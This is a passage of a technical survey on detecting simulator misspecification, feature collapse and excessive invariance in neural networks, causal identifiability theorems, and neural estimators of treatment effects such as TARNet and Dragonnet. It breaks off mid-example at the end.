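Bayesian inference uses data to update prior beliefs about unknown quantities, and expresses the updated beliefs as a posterior distribution. In amortized Bayesian inference, researchers train networks once on many simulated data sets and can then obtain a posterior for new data almost instantly. One network summarizes the data set and another turns the summary into a posterior. If the simulator misrepresents reality, the posterior may be wrong with no obvious sign of error.

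In the simplest experiment, each data set contained 100 points scattered around an unknown centre in the plane, and the task was to estimate the centre's two coordinates. The simulator drew each coordinate from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then added noise with the same standard deviation. The researchers later changed the noise and checked whether the summaries revealed the change.

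If the noise level is known, the averages of the 100 points in each direction are sufficient for estimating the centre. A minimal sufficient summary keeps these two numbers and drops the scatter of the points around them, which is the main evidence about the noise. Across simulated data sets, each average has a variance of 1 + 1/100 = 1.01. If the noise had twice the assumed standard deviation, the variance would be 1 + 4/100 = 1.04, which is almost indistinguishable from 1.01. The network would still give a standard error of about 0.1 for each coordinate, although the true figure would be about 0.2.

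To compare the summaries of real and simulated data, Schmitt and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2 E[k(s, t)].

Here s and s′ are summaries of two simulated data sets, t and t′ are summaries of two observed ones, and k measures similarity, with higher values for summaries that are closer together. The MMD is zero if the two distributions of summaries are identical. To set an alarm threshold, the researchers repeatedly calculated the MMD for new simulated data and chose the value that only 5% of the results exceeded. During training they also used an MMD penalty to make the summaries of simulated data follow a standard normal distribution, which makes outliers easier to recognize.

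The test could detect the wrong noise scale with four summary numbers but not with two. The extra numbers probably helped because the training penalty requires all four to vary independently, and the two averages can't provide that much variation. The network therefore has to use something else in the data, such as the scatter. In simulated data the sample variance in one direction is 1, give or take 0.14, so a value near 4 would be easy to detect.

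When the noise was wrong, estimates of the centre stayed fairly accurate with the two-number summary but became less accurate with the larger, four-number one. A summary number that reveals unusual data also takes the second network outside the range it was trained on. Schmitt and colleagues therefore suggest a larger summary when detecting a wrong model matters most, and a smaller one when robust estimates matter more.

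They also applied the test to a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, using 192 summary numbers. When given five simulated epidemics from a wrong model, the test almost always detected the error. When given only one, it detected a model without government interventions 99.8% of the time, but a model without a stage for infected carriers only 63% of the time. The real German data passed the test, and the researchers concluded that their model was well specified. That conclusion seems too strong, because they had only one real epidemic, and with one epidemic the test fails to detect a missing carrier stage more than a third of the time.

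A high MMD is also an imperfect guide to how wrong an estimate is. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to infer handwriting style from the digits 0 to 4 and then showed them the digits 5 to 9. Every new digit raised the MMD far above its usual level. Of the five, 9 raised it most but had the smallest typical error in the inferred style.

### Feature collapse

The same loss of information can make a network give an unfamiliar input the same summary as a familiar one. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "feature collapse" for this in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*.

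The simplest example has two measurements, both usually between about −3 and 3. The label depends only on the sign of the first, so an accurate classifier can ignore the second. A classifier that does so will summarize a case with the values 1 and 1,000 the same way as an ordinary case. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the second measurement is. An extreme blood value should trigger an alarm, but an extreme temperature on a distant planet should not, and the training data do not show which kind of measurement it is.

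In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), the same group trained a network to separate two clusters of points in a plane. The network mapped the whole plane onto a line, placing a point far from both clusters on top of one of them. Methods that measure how far an input's summary lies from those of the training data cannot detect such a point.

The usual remedy is to make the network preserve distances approximately, so that for any two inputs x and x′

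a × distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(Φ(x), Φ(x′)) ≤ b × distance(x, x′),

where Φ(x) is again the summary and a is greater than zero. The lower limit prevents different inputs from sharing a summary. The upper limit prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a large change in the summary. The 2021 design combines residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, with a cap on how much each layer can stretch distances.

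The group tested this on classifiers trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, using house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The score was how often a random house number received higher uncertainty than a random familiar photograph, so guessing would score 50%. One method scored 49.8% without distance preservation and 95.9% with it. A second method improved from 87.6% to 95.8%. But the versions with distance preservation also used a newer network architecture with residual connections. An ordinary classifier with that architecture but no cap on stretching scored 93.2%, so the cap may account for little of the gain. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) likewise attributes most of the protection against collapse to residual connections. In that study, requiring the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse.

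Preserving distances added little computing time in the 2021 design, but its accuracy on the photographs was 95.6%, compared with 96.2% for the ordinary classifier. The 2020 method took 3.5 times as long to run and was 94.9% accurate. Five ordinary networks used together detected house numbers slightly better than any of these, but required five times as much computation as one network. The 2021 design does not guarantee the inequality, because the layers that reduce an image's resolution violate it.

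The uncertainty estimates also helped identify cases with larger errors in the estimated treatment effect. On the infant health benchmark, van Amersfoort and colleagues deferred 10% of cases to an expert. The typical error among the remaining cases was 0.91 when they deferred random cases and 0.48 when they deferred the most uncertain ones.

### Collapse in specialized systems

Work in 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on networks trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Domain Feature Collapse* that a minimal sufficient summary for such a network contains no information about the kind of image. Every training image is a tissue slide, so knowing this does not help the network distinguish one tissue from another. The proof assumes full compression under the information bottleneck, which ordinary training may not achieve.

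The researchers tested the idea on 11 specialized data sets, leaving out a third of the classes in each. The table shows the false alarm rate, which is the share of familiar images a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The figures are averages over ten data sets, because the researchers treated the eleventh, photographs of rocks, as an outlier.

| Detection method | False alarms, unrelated images | False alarms, unseen classes of the same kind |
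|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the specialized network | 38.9% | 61.8% |
| Distance between the specialized network's summaries (Mahalanobis) | 16.2% | 59.9% |
| Distance between a general network's summaries | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| General network as a filter, then the specialized network | 2.5% | 64.3% |

For a network trained on colon tissue, the false alarm rate based on confidence was 38% when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, and 53% averaged over eight unrelated collections. The paper's abstract gives 53% as the figure for digits. Both rates are poor, since no person would confuse these images with tissue.

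According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), feature collapse makes detection from a network's high-level summary impossible. The table suggests the collapse in these networks was only partial. Measuring distances between the specialized network's own summaries produced less than half as many false alarms as using its confidence, so the summaries still contained some information about the kind of image. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this information directly.

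The proposed remedy first passes each image to a general network, trained on many kinds of images, and rejects images that lie too far from the specialized network's training images. The specialized network handles the rest. The filter rejects about 1% of familiar images by design, and it works badly when the training data contain oddities. The rock data included a marble countertop, and the false alarm rate for unrelated images stayed at 52.5%. The filter barely affects the detection of unseen classes. In a car, it might detect that a camera had switched to infrared, but it would probably not detect a new kind of vehicle on an ordinary road.

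Other recent papers examine how training brings summaries together. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) connects the problem to neural collapse, in which the summaries of all training examples in a class converge on one point, and describes a particularly severe form in networks trained on one kind of image. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) warns that center loss, a penalty designed to pull examples of a class together, makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also links the two kinds of collapse and proposes a way to estimate uncertainty without retraining the classifier.

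Engineers can check for collapse by comparing the summaries of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that if the two sets lie at clearly different distances from the centres of the classes, none of the unfamiliar inputs has collapsed onto a familiar one. Valentin proposes withholding part of the training data for such a test. Both checks cover only the kinds of unfamiliar input that the engineers thought to include.

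### Excessive invariance

A network can also give the same summary to inputs that a person would label differently. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call this excessive invariance and first demonstrated it with points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10. Their network classified every point correctly, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one along a calculated path without changing the network's output.

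They then built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of numbers, uses the first 1,000 to score 1,000 possible classes, and does not use the rest. They combined the class scores of one image with the unused numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the class scores of the first. A gradient-based search produced nearly the same effect in a standard network, so the reversible design was not the cause.

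Another experiment showed how training can produce this. Researchers added a single pixel to each training image of a handwritten digit, in a position that revealed the correct answer. A standard network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 74% of test images without the pixel. When background textures revealed the answer during training and were random during testing, the error rate was 88%. The network could classify the training images without learning the shapes of the digits because an easier clue was always available.

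To remedy this, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier to guess the label from the ignored numbers, and trained the main network to prevent this. This forces information about the label into the part of the summary that the network uses. In the reversible network, the method reduced the error from 57% to 35% without the pixel and from 74% to 60% with random textures. The errors remained high, and the method requires a reversible network and a second classifier.

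Training a network to withstand small changes to an image can worsen excessive invariance, the tendency to keep the same answer when a change to the image has altered the correct label. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks trained this way were more likely than ordinary ones to make this error. A safety test that measures only resistance to small changes would count some of these failures as successes.

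### Error rates and frequency in use

In these experiments, researchers knew the correct posterior, the radius of every point or which images were unfamiliar, so they could measure errors that ordinary records would not show. They also chose how often unfamiliar inputs appeared and how strange they were. Yang and colleagues argue that specialized systems do receive unrelated images, for instance when a mislabelled chest X-ray reaches a tissue classifier, but they do not estimate how often this happens.

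The usefulness of an alarm depends heavily on that frequency. A detector like the filter in the table catches 95% of unfamiliar images and has a false alarm rate of 2.5%. If 1,000 of every 10,000 images are unfamiliar, it raises 950 correct alarms and 225 false ones. If only one in 10,000 is unfamiliar, it raises about 250 false alarms for each correct one. A car that braked at every alarm would then probably be more dangerous than one without the detector.

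## Proofs about what networks can learn from observation alone

Even a network that kept every detail of its training records would be limited in what it could learn about causes, because the records may not contain the answer. An example with two lamps and a coin proves this.

### Two lamps that always match

Every minute, a machine tosses a fair coin out of sight. Two lamps, X and Y, then either both light up or both stay dark. At least two wirings could explain what an observer sees. In the copying model, the coin controls X, and a wire from X makes Y copy it. In the hidden-coin model, the coin controls each lamp through its own wire, and neither lamp affects the other.

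| | Copying model | Hidden-coin model |
|---|---|---|
| What controls X | The coin | The coin |
| What controls Y | Lamp X | The coin |
| Both lamps lit | 50% | 50% |
| Both lamps dark | 50% | 50% |
| Y lit if someone switches X on, P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 1)) | 100% | 50% |

The models give the same probability to everything the observer could see, so no method can determine which model is correct from any number of observations. Switching X on by hand a few times would almost certainly show which one is.

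The observations narrow the answer to between 50% and 100%. The lamps are lit together half the time, so Y must be lit at least half the time if someone keeps X switched on. What Y would do the rest of the time is unknown, as it was for the detector without weather records. The two models give the lowest and highest values in this range.

A treatment can also have an effect that doesn't show up as a correlation. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa et al., 2020) gives an example in which each patient has two hidden coins. Patients take a treatment if their coins match, and they recover if the first coin shows heads, whether or not they are treated. The treatment would also cure patients with tails on the first coin and heads on the second, but they never take it because their coins don't match. In the records, half of the treated patients and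 half of the untreated patients recover. If everyone took the treatment, three quarters would recover.

### Two treatments with the same trial results

Experiments can distinguish the two lamp models, but other pairs of models predict the same result for every experiment. Suppose a trial assigns a treatment by coin toss, and half the patients in each group recover. Let X = 1 denote treatment, Y = 1 denote recovery, and U denote a hidden fair coin toss for each patient.

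- In the no-effect model, Y = U. The hidden coin alone decides who recovers.
- In the reversal model, Y = X ⊕ U, where ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. Patients with U = 0 recover only if treated, and patients with U = 1 recover only if untreated.

Both models predict a 50% recovery rate whether everyone or no one is treated. They differ about a patient who took the treatment and died. Under the no-effect model, the patient would have died anyway, while under the reversal model, the patient would certainly have survived without the treatment. A larger trial could not distinguish the models, and no one can observe what would have happened to the same patient untreated. The missed cyclist posed the same problem with less extreme numbers.

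### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues generalize both examples in the causal hierarchy theorem. It covers structural causal models without loops and with finitely many variables, each taking finitely many values. In their terms, one level of question collapses to a lower one if every model that matches the true model on all the lower-level answers also matches it on all the higher-level answers. They prove that the models for which any such collapse occurs form a set of measure zero.

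The proof constructs rivals to the true model. If some variables affect others, a rival can have a single hidden variable that sets them all, as in the hidden-coin model. If no variable affects another, a rival can include an effect that doesn't change the observations, as in the treatment that would help only people who never take it. One of these constructions is always possible, so observations never determine the results of all interventions. For the step from interventions to counterfactuals, the responses of two kinds of case are swapped with a small probability in the rival model.

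"Measure zero" means having no volume. A line on a square has no area, so a dart thrown at random has zero probability of landing exactly on it. Likewise, a causal model sampled at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

Exceptions still exist, but only at the step from interventions to counterfactuals. The copying model is one, because experiments show that Y always follows X, which determines every counterfactual. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that fully deterministic models are also exceptions. Engineers design switches and relays to behave deterministically, so exceptions may be common among real devices even though they have no volume in the space of all models.

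The theorem also does not establish how far the rival's answers differ from the true ones. The swap in the proof can be very rare, which makes the difference tiny. The range of possible answers must be worked out case by case, and can be narrow enough for a practical decision.

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference remains possible despite the theorem, since analysts can combine data with assumptions. One common assumption, faithfulness, is that variables are independent in the data only if the causal graph implies it, and not because effects happen to cancel out. Although its defenders point out that the exceptions have measure zero, control systems produce such cancellations on purpose. For example, a cruise control opens the throttle on hills to hold a car's speed constant, so speed and throttle are uncorrelated in the data even though the throttle affects the speed.

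### Neural causal models

A large enough neural network can approximate any function as closely as desired. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves, using structural causal models built from neural networks, that even such a network would not learn what causes what from any amount of observational data.

A neural causal model has one network for each variable, which computes the variable's value from its direct causes and from random numbers between 0 and 1. Two networks can share a random number, which then acts as an unmeasured confounder. To simulate an intervention, the analyst replaces a variable's network with a constant.

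Xia and colleagues prove that for every structural causal model on discrete variables, some neural causal model matches it at all three levels of the causal hierarchy. This holds because networks can represent the equations, and a function of uniform random numbers can produce any distribution of noise. They also show that the hierarchy theorem still applies. For almost every true system, if a neural causal model fits the observations perfectly, there is another that fits equally well but predicts different effects of interventions.

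The lamp example shows why. In the copying version, a random number feeds the network for X, whose output feeds the network for Y. In the hidden-coin version, the same random number feeds both networks. Both versions give probability one half to "both lit" and one half to "both dark", so they have the same training loss of about 0.69 per observation, the lowest average any model can achieve. If training favours one version, the cause must be something other than the data, such as the design of the networks or their random starting values.

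Xia and colleagues take the missing information from a causal graph. Besides the usual arrows, the graph has a mark between any two variables that may share an unmeasured cause. The arrows determine which variables each network takes as input, and the marks determine which networks share random numbers. If the graph is correct, some model of this restricted form still reproduces the true system's response to every intervention.

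For the lamps, a graph with an arrow from X to Y and no hidden common cause implies a 100% probability that Y is on when someone switches X on. With a hidden common cause and no arrow, the probability is 50%. If the graph allows both an arrow and a hidden common cause, any probability from 50% to 100% fits the data.

### Fitting two networks to the same data

Pearl's do-calculus, a set of algebraic rules, can determine whether an effect is identifiable from a graph and observational data. Xia and colleagues propose a way to do this by training networks:

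1. Build two neural causal models with the same graph.
2. Train both to fit the data, but add a reward for a large effect to one and a reward for a small effect to the other.
3. Reduce the weight of the reward during training, so that fitting the data takes priority in the end.
4. Compare the two effects. If they agree within a chosen threshold, report the effect as identifiable and return its value. Otherwise, report that the data and the graph do not determine it.

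They prove that, with unlimited data and perfect training, this procedure gives the right verdict for every effect, provided every combination of values has some chance of occurring. The lamps don't meet this condition because they never differ. If they differed once in a thousand tosses, and the graph allowed both an arrow and a hidden common cause, the two networks would give about 49.95% and 99.95%.

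The researchers tested the procedure on simulated data from eight small graphs, and the effect was identifiable in four. One of these was the front-door graph, in which a treatment and an outcome share a hidden cause, but the treatment affects the outcome only through a measured intermediate step. An analyst can estimate the treatment's effect on that step and the step's effect on the outcome, then combine the two. The four unidentifiable cases included the "bow", in which the treatment affects the outcome directly and the two also share a hidden cause, as in the lamp example when the graph allows both an arrow and a hidden cause.

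Over 3,000 rounds of training, the gap between the two networks slowly shrank towards zero for the identifiable effects, but quickly grew and stayed large for the others. The procedure was therefore accurate on unidentifiable effects throughout, and perfect on two of the four graphs, but it recognized identifiable effects only gradually. Stopping training too early would mostly cause it to label identifiable effects as unidentifiable, which is safer than the opposite error.

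For the identifiable effects, the researchers also compared the neural causal model's estimates with those of an ordinary generative network that treated correlation as causation. Both models fitted the observations better as the sample grew, but the ordinary network still got the effect wrong on three of the four graphs. It got the fourth right only because correlation and effect coincide there. The neural causal model was about as accurate as a leading statistical method designed for estimating such effects.

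These tests support the theory on small problems whose graphs the researchers knew. The published training procedure sums probabilities over combinations of values, and 20 yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations. A more serious limitation is that the procedure doesn't check whether the graph is correct. If an analyst wrongly assumes that the lamps have no hidden common cause, both networks will give 100%, and the procedure will report a wrong answer as identifiable.

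### Coarser variables

Nobody can draw a causal graph with a node for every pixel of a camera image. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, therefore define the causal model on coarser variables. To construct these, they first sort the original variables into clusters, then group the joint values of each cluster.

One of their examples concerns restaurant meals and body mass index. The carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish form one group, and all combinations with the same calories count as one value. A dish with 90 g of carbohydrate and one with 40 g of fat both contain 360 calories, so the coarse model treats them as identical. The grouping must not create loops, so no variable outside a group can be both an effect of one member and a cause of another. The analyst then needs a causal graph only for the coarse variables and trains a neural causal model on those.

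This makes large problems more manageable, but observation alone is still not enough. If X and Y were photographs of the two lamps, sorting the photographs into "lit" and "dark" would lead back to the same two models. Coarse variables can also lose causal information, as learned summaries can. If fat and carbohydrate affect weight differently at equal calories, setting the meal to 360 calories has no single effect on weight, because the effect depends on which ingredient the cook changes.

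### Agents that cope with change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assume that an agent already performs well after its surroundings change, and ask what it must have learned. An agent is a system that chooses actions to maximize some measured benefit. Its regret is the average benefit it misses compared with the best possible policy, or rule for choosing actions.

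To illustrate the method, suppose the agent can bet that Y will light up, winning £3 if it does and losing £1 if it does not. The agent decides before seeing either lamp, but it knows that, with probability q, someone will switch X on and leave Y alone, and that otherwise they will switch Y off. Y then lights up with probability q in the copying model and q/2 in the hidden-coin model.

Betting pays on average when this chance is above 25%. A perfect agent therefore starts betting at q = 25% if Y copies X, and at q = 50% if a hidden coin controls both. Someone who saw only the bets could work out the wiring from the value of q at which the agent starts betting, so the agent's policy must contain that information.

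An imperfect agent gives a less exact answer. If its regret is at most £0.20, it might start betting anywhere between 20% and 30% in the copying model, and between 40% and 60% in the hidden-coin model. These ranges don't overlap, but they begin to when the regret reaches a third of a pound, and the bets may then fail to reveal the causal structure.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of a certain kind, a perfect agent's policies are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the benefit, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent has small regret, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to that regret. The reconstruction can then miss weak causal links, but it does not add false ones.

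The assumptions are demanding. The agent must do well after every "local" intervention on every variable in the environment, and after every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for instance by fixing or shifting its value. The best action must depend on how the environment behaves, and whoever does the reconstruction must know the agent's objective.

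Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's action does not influence the environment that determines its benefit. This is true of a classifier or a bet, but not of a car whose braking changes what happens next. They made the assumption mainly to simplify the proof and expect that they could drop it.

They tested the reconstruction in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. It found the right direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even when the agent's regret could be up to 30% of the difference in benefit between its two actions. They computed the agent's choices directly, without training a network, so the test shows that the reconstruction can work when the agent makes mistakes, but not that trained networks meet the theorem's conditions.

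### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. The environment has fixed rules and a finite number of states, and the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other. A world model here gives the probability P that a given action in one state leads to a given next state.

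Suppose a robot can push a door that sometimes opens. Someone offers it two goals: the door opens at most 20 times in 100 pushes, or it opens more than 20 times. A capable robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. One can estimate how often the door opens by changing the number 20 until the robot's choice flips.

The theorem concerns agents that can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals and whose probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the reconstructed probability is then at most

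√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with P = 50%, n = 51 and δ = 10%, the error is at most about 10.5 percentage points. For an event with P = 1%, the limit is 2.1 points, twice the probability itself. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 points for the same event would require about 22,000 subgoals. The bound tightens faster for nearly perfect agents, but Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not have learned about some rare events, which may be the ones that matter most in safety work.

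They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have a world model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, their agent violated the theorem's conditions by failing completely at some goals. The reconstruction was still accurate on average, and its error fell as the agent mastered longer sequences.

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. Their proof also requires a fully observed environment, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which develops a language model to simulate the environments of other agents, cites this theorem for the broader claim that general-purpose agents need world models.

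### Whether the theorems conflict

The hierarchy theorem shows that observations alone do not determine the effects of interventions, while the agent theorems imply that capable agents have learned about such effects. These claims are compatible because the agent theorems do not restrict how the agent learned. Richens and Everitt make this point and add that they typically expect agents to have both observational and interventional data. In the 2025 experiment, the researchers trained the agent on the results of random actions, which amounts to a randomized experiment.

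Together, the theorems imply that an agent trained only on observations, without causal assumptions, has no guarantee of coping with change. Suppose it has watched the lamps for a year and must decide whether to bet at q = 35%. Betting gains £0.40 on average if Y copies X, and loses £0.30 if a hidden coin controls both. Its observations fit both models equally well. It might still choose correctly, by luck or because its design happens to favour the right model.

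The theorems also differ in how much causal knowledge they require of an agent. If two variables change at the same moment, an agent can pursue any goal without knowing which affects the other, because it only needs to know how its own actions change the pair. An agent that must cope with interference in either variable does need to know this. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

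### Text and interaction as evidence about interventions

Language models learn from text, and text includes reports of experiments. If someone writes that they switched X on fifty times and Y lit up every time, a reader has strong evidence for the copying model without touching a lamp. A network trained to predict text only observes words, but those words can describe interventions, so the hierarchy theorem does not by itself limit what a language model can learn about lamps, drugs or cameras.

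Systems that choose their own actions have even more direct evidence, because they collect interventional data, as multi-armed bandits do. Bareinboim (2025) includes randomized experiments among the data for answering causal questions. Networks pretrained on simulated causal systems get causal information through the choice of simulators.

But a network may not learn this information even when it is available. Text contains many correlations that writers mistook for effects, and a network trained to predict text has to predict those too. Reports also cover only experiments that somebody carried out. No text contains the result of brightening images for a camera that nobody has built, so a model would have to reason from similar cameras and assume that the same causes apply. Benchmarks can measure how well current language models do this.

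A record of actions is not always a record of interventions. In a driving log, hazards confound braking and collisions, just as severity confounded treatment and outcome in the hospital records. The log could replace an experiment only if it also recorded what the drivers were reacting to, or if some of the braking had been random.

Records of a board game come much closer to meeting this condition. Richens and Everitt discuss a network that Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered this representation, its predictions changed to match the altered position. The moves completely determine the position, so a list of them leaves no cause of the position hidden.

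## Experiments on effect estimators with causal structure built in

An analyst who has recorded every confounder can calculate an effect with the adjustment formula, but has to estimate the formula's terms from limited data. A network trained only to predict outcomes may estimate these terms badly, because its training does not distinguish the treatment from other inputs. Several groups have therefore designed networks and training procedures that account for the separate roles of treatment, outcome and confounders.

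### One branch for each treatment

Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016), in *Estimating individual treatment effect*, designed TARNet, the basic network in the experiments with deferral. An earlier network had received the treatment as one extra number beside a long summary of the patient, and could end up almost ignoring it. TARNet leaves the treatment out of the summary and has two branches that take the summary as input. One branch predicts the outcome with treatment and the other predicts it without. Training repeats three steps:

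1. Draw a small batch of patients and compute a summary of each.
2. Predict each patient's outcome with the branch for the treatment that patient actually received.
3. Adjust that branch and the shared layers to reduce the prediction error, weighting the cases so that the treated and untreated groups count equally.

To estimate an effect for a new patient, the analyst runs both branches and subtracts one prediction from the other.

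The balanced variant, called counterfactual regression, adds a balancing penalty to this training:

loss = prediction error + λ × complexity of the branches + α × distance between the summaries of treated and untreated patients.

The distance is either the MMD or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one group's summaries would have to move to match the other's. Setting α to zero gives TARNet.

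The penalty comes from a theorem that bounds the error in the estimated effects. That error depends partly on how well the network predicts outcomes under the treatments that patients did not receive. Shalit and colleagues compare making these predictions to predicting outcomes in a "topsy-turvy" world where doctors make the opposite choice for every patient. Nobody can measure the error in that world, but the distance limits how much it can exceed the error in the real one. They prove that the average squared error in the estimated effects is at most twice the following total: the prediction error among treated patients, plus the prediction error among untreated patients, plus a constant times the distance, minus an allowance for noise that no model could predict. In a randomized trial the distance is zero, and the task reduces to predicting outcomes well with and without treatment.

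The theorem assumes an invertible summary, so it does not cover a network that balances the groups by dropping a confounder. The constant usually cannot be computed, so analysts have to choose α by trial and error, with no true effect to check their choice against.

### A branch that predicts treatment

*Adapting Neural Networks for the Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Shi, Blei and Veitch, 2019) introduced Dragonnet, which adds a third branch to TARNet. The new branch predicts from the shared summary whether the patient received treatment. The loss is the squared error in the outcome plus α times the error in the predicted treatment.

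The design relies on Rosenbaum and Rubin's proof that adjusting for the propensity score is enough to remove bias from the average effect. Characteristics that influence only the outcome therefore add noise, and Shi and colleagues want the summary to retain less information about them. They keep the third branch very simple, so the summary has to encode the propensity score in a form that needs little further processing.

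This reverses the incentive that balancing creates, because the third branch's error falls when the summary helps predict who received treatment. In the severity example, dropping severity would raise the third branch's average cross-entropy error from 0.33 to 0.69, the value for pure guessing. A confounder that strongly influences the choice of treatment is therefore likely to stay in Dragonnet's summary.

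### The doubly robust score

TARNet and Dragonnet both subtract one predicted outcome from another, so errors in the predictions pass directly into the estimated effect. A doubly robust estimator uses the propensity score to correct those errors.

Suppose we want the risk of a bad outcome if everyone received treatment. For patients with characteristics x, let m be the true risk with treatment and e the true probability of treatment, and let m̂ and ê be a network's estimates of them. We start from the prediction m̂. The treated patients show how wrong it is, since each of them has a real outcome y and an error y − m̂. Only some patients receive treatment, so we divide each error by ê to make the treated patients represent everyone like them:

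score = m̂ + (t / ê) × (y − m̂),

where t is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. If the records contain all the confounders, the second term averages (e / ê) × (m − m̂) among patients with characteristics x. The bias of the score is therefore

m̂ − m + (e / ê) × (m − m̂) = (m̂ − m) × (ê − e) / ê.

This is the error of the outcome model multiplied by the relative error of the treatment model. It is zero if either model is right, which gives the method its name. The same steps with untreated patients give the risk without treatment, and the difference between the two scores is the effect.

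Severe patients in the example have a 30% risk with treatment and a 90% chance of receiving it. Suppose the outcome model's estimate m̂ is 10% too high, at 33%, and the estimated propensity score ê is 10% too low, at 81%. The outcome model alone is then off by three percentage points. Weighting the observed outcomes by the estimated propensity score, without an outcome model, gives 30% × 0.9 / 0.81 = 33.3%, which is a similar error. The doubly robust score averages 33% + (0.9 / 0.81) × (30% − 33%) = 29.7%, which is only about 1% below the true 30%.

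The correction can also increase the error when treatment is rare. Mild patients have a 5% risk with treatment and a 10% chance of receiving it. If m̂ is 5.5% and ê is 2%, the score averages 5.5% + 5 × (5% − 5.5%) = 3%. The error grows from 0.5 to 2 percentage points because the estimated propensity score gives each treated patient five times the correct weight.

Targeted regularization, also by Shi and colleagues, builds the correction into training. It adds one adjustable number, ε, to the network and uses it to shift every predicted outcome:

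adjusted prediction = predicted outcome + ε × h,

where h is 1/ê for treated patients and −1/(1 − ê) for untreated ones. Training then also penalizes the squared error of the adjusted predictions. At the best value of ε, a slight change in either direction leaves the penalty the same. This happens exactly when the remaining errors, multiplied by h, average zero. Those products are the correction terms of the doubly robust score, so the adjusted predictions need no further correction. The extra penalty also links the three branches, because an outcome prediction now depends on the estimated probability of treatment.

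### Cross-fitting and double machine learning

A flexible network can fit its training data too closely. In the extreme case it memorizes every outcome, so y − m̂ is always zero and the correction disappears. Cross-fitting prevents this by scoring each case with models that did not train on it. The analyst splits the data into, say, five parts, trains both models on four of them and calculates scores for the fifth. After doing this for each part, the analyst averages all the scores.

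Double machine learning combines this kind of data splitting with estimators that small errors in the underlying models barely affect. Yu and Sun (2024), in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, describe a common version. One model predicts the outcome from the characteristics alone, and another predicts the treatment. The analyst then estimates the effect by comparing the part of the outcome that the first model didn't predict with the part of the treatment that the second didn't predict.

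In the example, severe patients have an average risk of 32% and a 90% chance of treatment. For treated patients, the leftover treatment is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the leftover risk is 30% − 32% = −2 points. Dividing the leftover risk by the leftover treatment gives −20 points, the true effect. Untreated severe patients have a leftover treatment of −0.9 and a leftover risk of +18 points, which also give −20 points.

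The method suits neural networks because they often need a lot of data to become accurate. If sixteen times as much data halves each model's error, the product of the two errors falls to a quarter, just as the error of a simple average would.

Shi and colleagues nevertheless found that splitting the data made their estimates worse. On one benchmark, the error of Dragonnet with targeted regularization was 0.20 on held-out cases and 0.11 when they used all the data for both training and estimation. They mention similar results from preliminary tests of cross-fitting, and cite a proof that reusing data does not invalidate estimates from neural networks. The benchmark has only 747 cases, so holding some back is a significant loss of data.

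### Networks that follow a causal graph

The estimators above handle one treatment and one outcome. A deep structural causal model has a neural network for each equation in a causal graph, so an analyst can intervene on any variable and ask about individual cases. Neural causal models have the same layout, but Xia and colleagues use them mainly to find out whether an effect is identifiable. In *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020), Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker focus on inferring the noise behind a particular observation.

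Their main tool is the normalizing flow, a network of reversible steps that turns simple noise, such as a draw from a bell curve, into realistic values. Because the steps are reversible, the analyst can calculate how probable a recorded value is and which noise would have produced it. Training adjusts the steps to make the recorded values as probable as possible. A causal normalizing flow models all the variables in one network and restricts its connections so that each variable depends only on its causes in the graph and on noise.

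Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie (2023), in *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality*, call the three steps of a counterfactual abduction, action and prediction. The two stopping distances from the earlier example show how they work. Suppose a trained flow has learned that

stopping distance = 30 m + s × noise,

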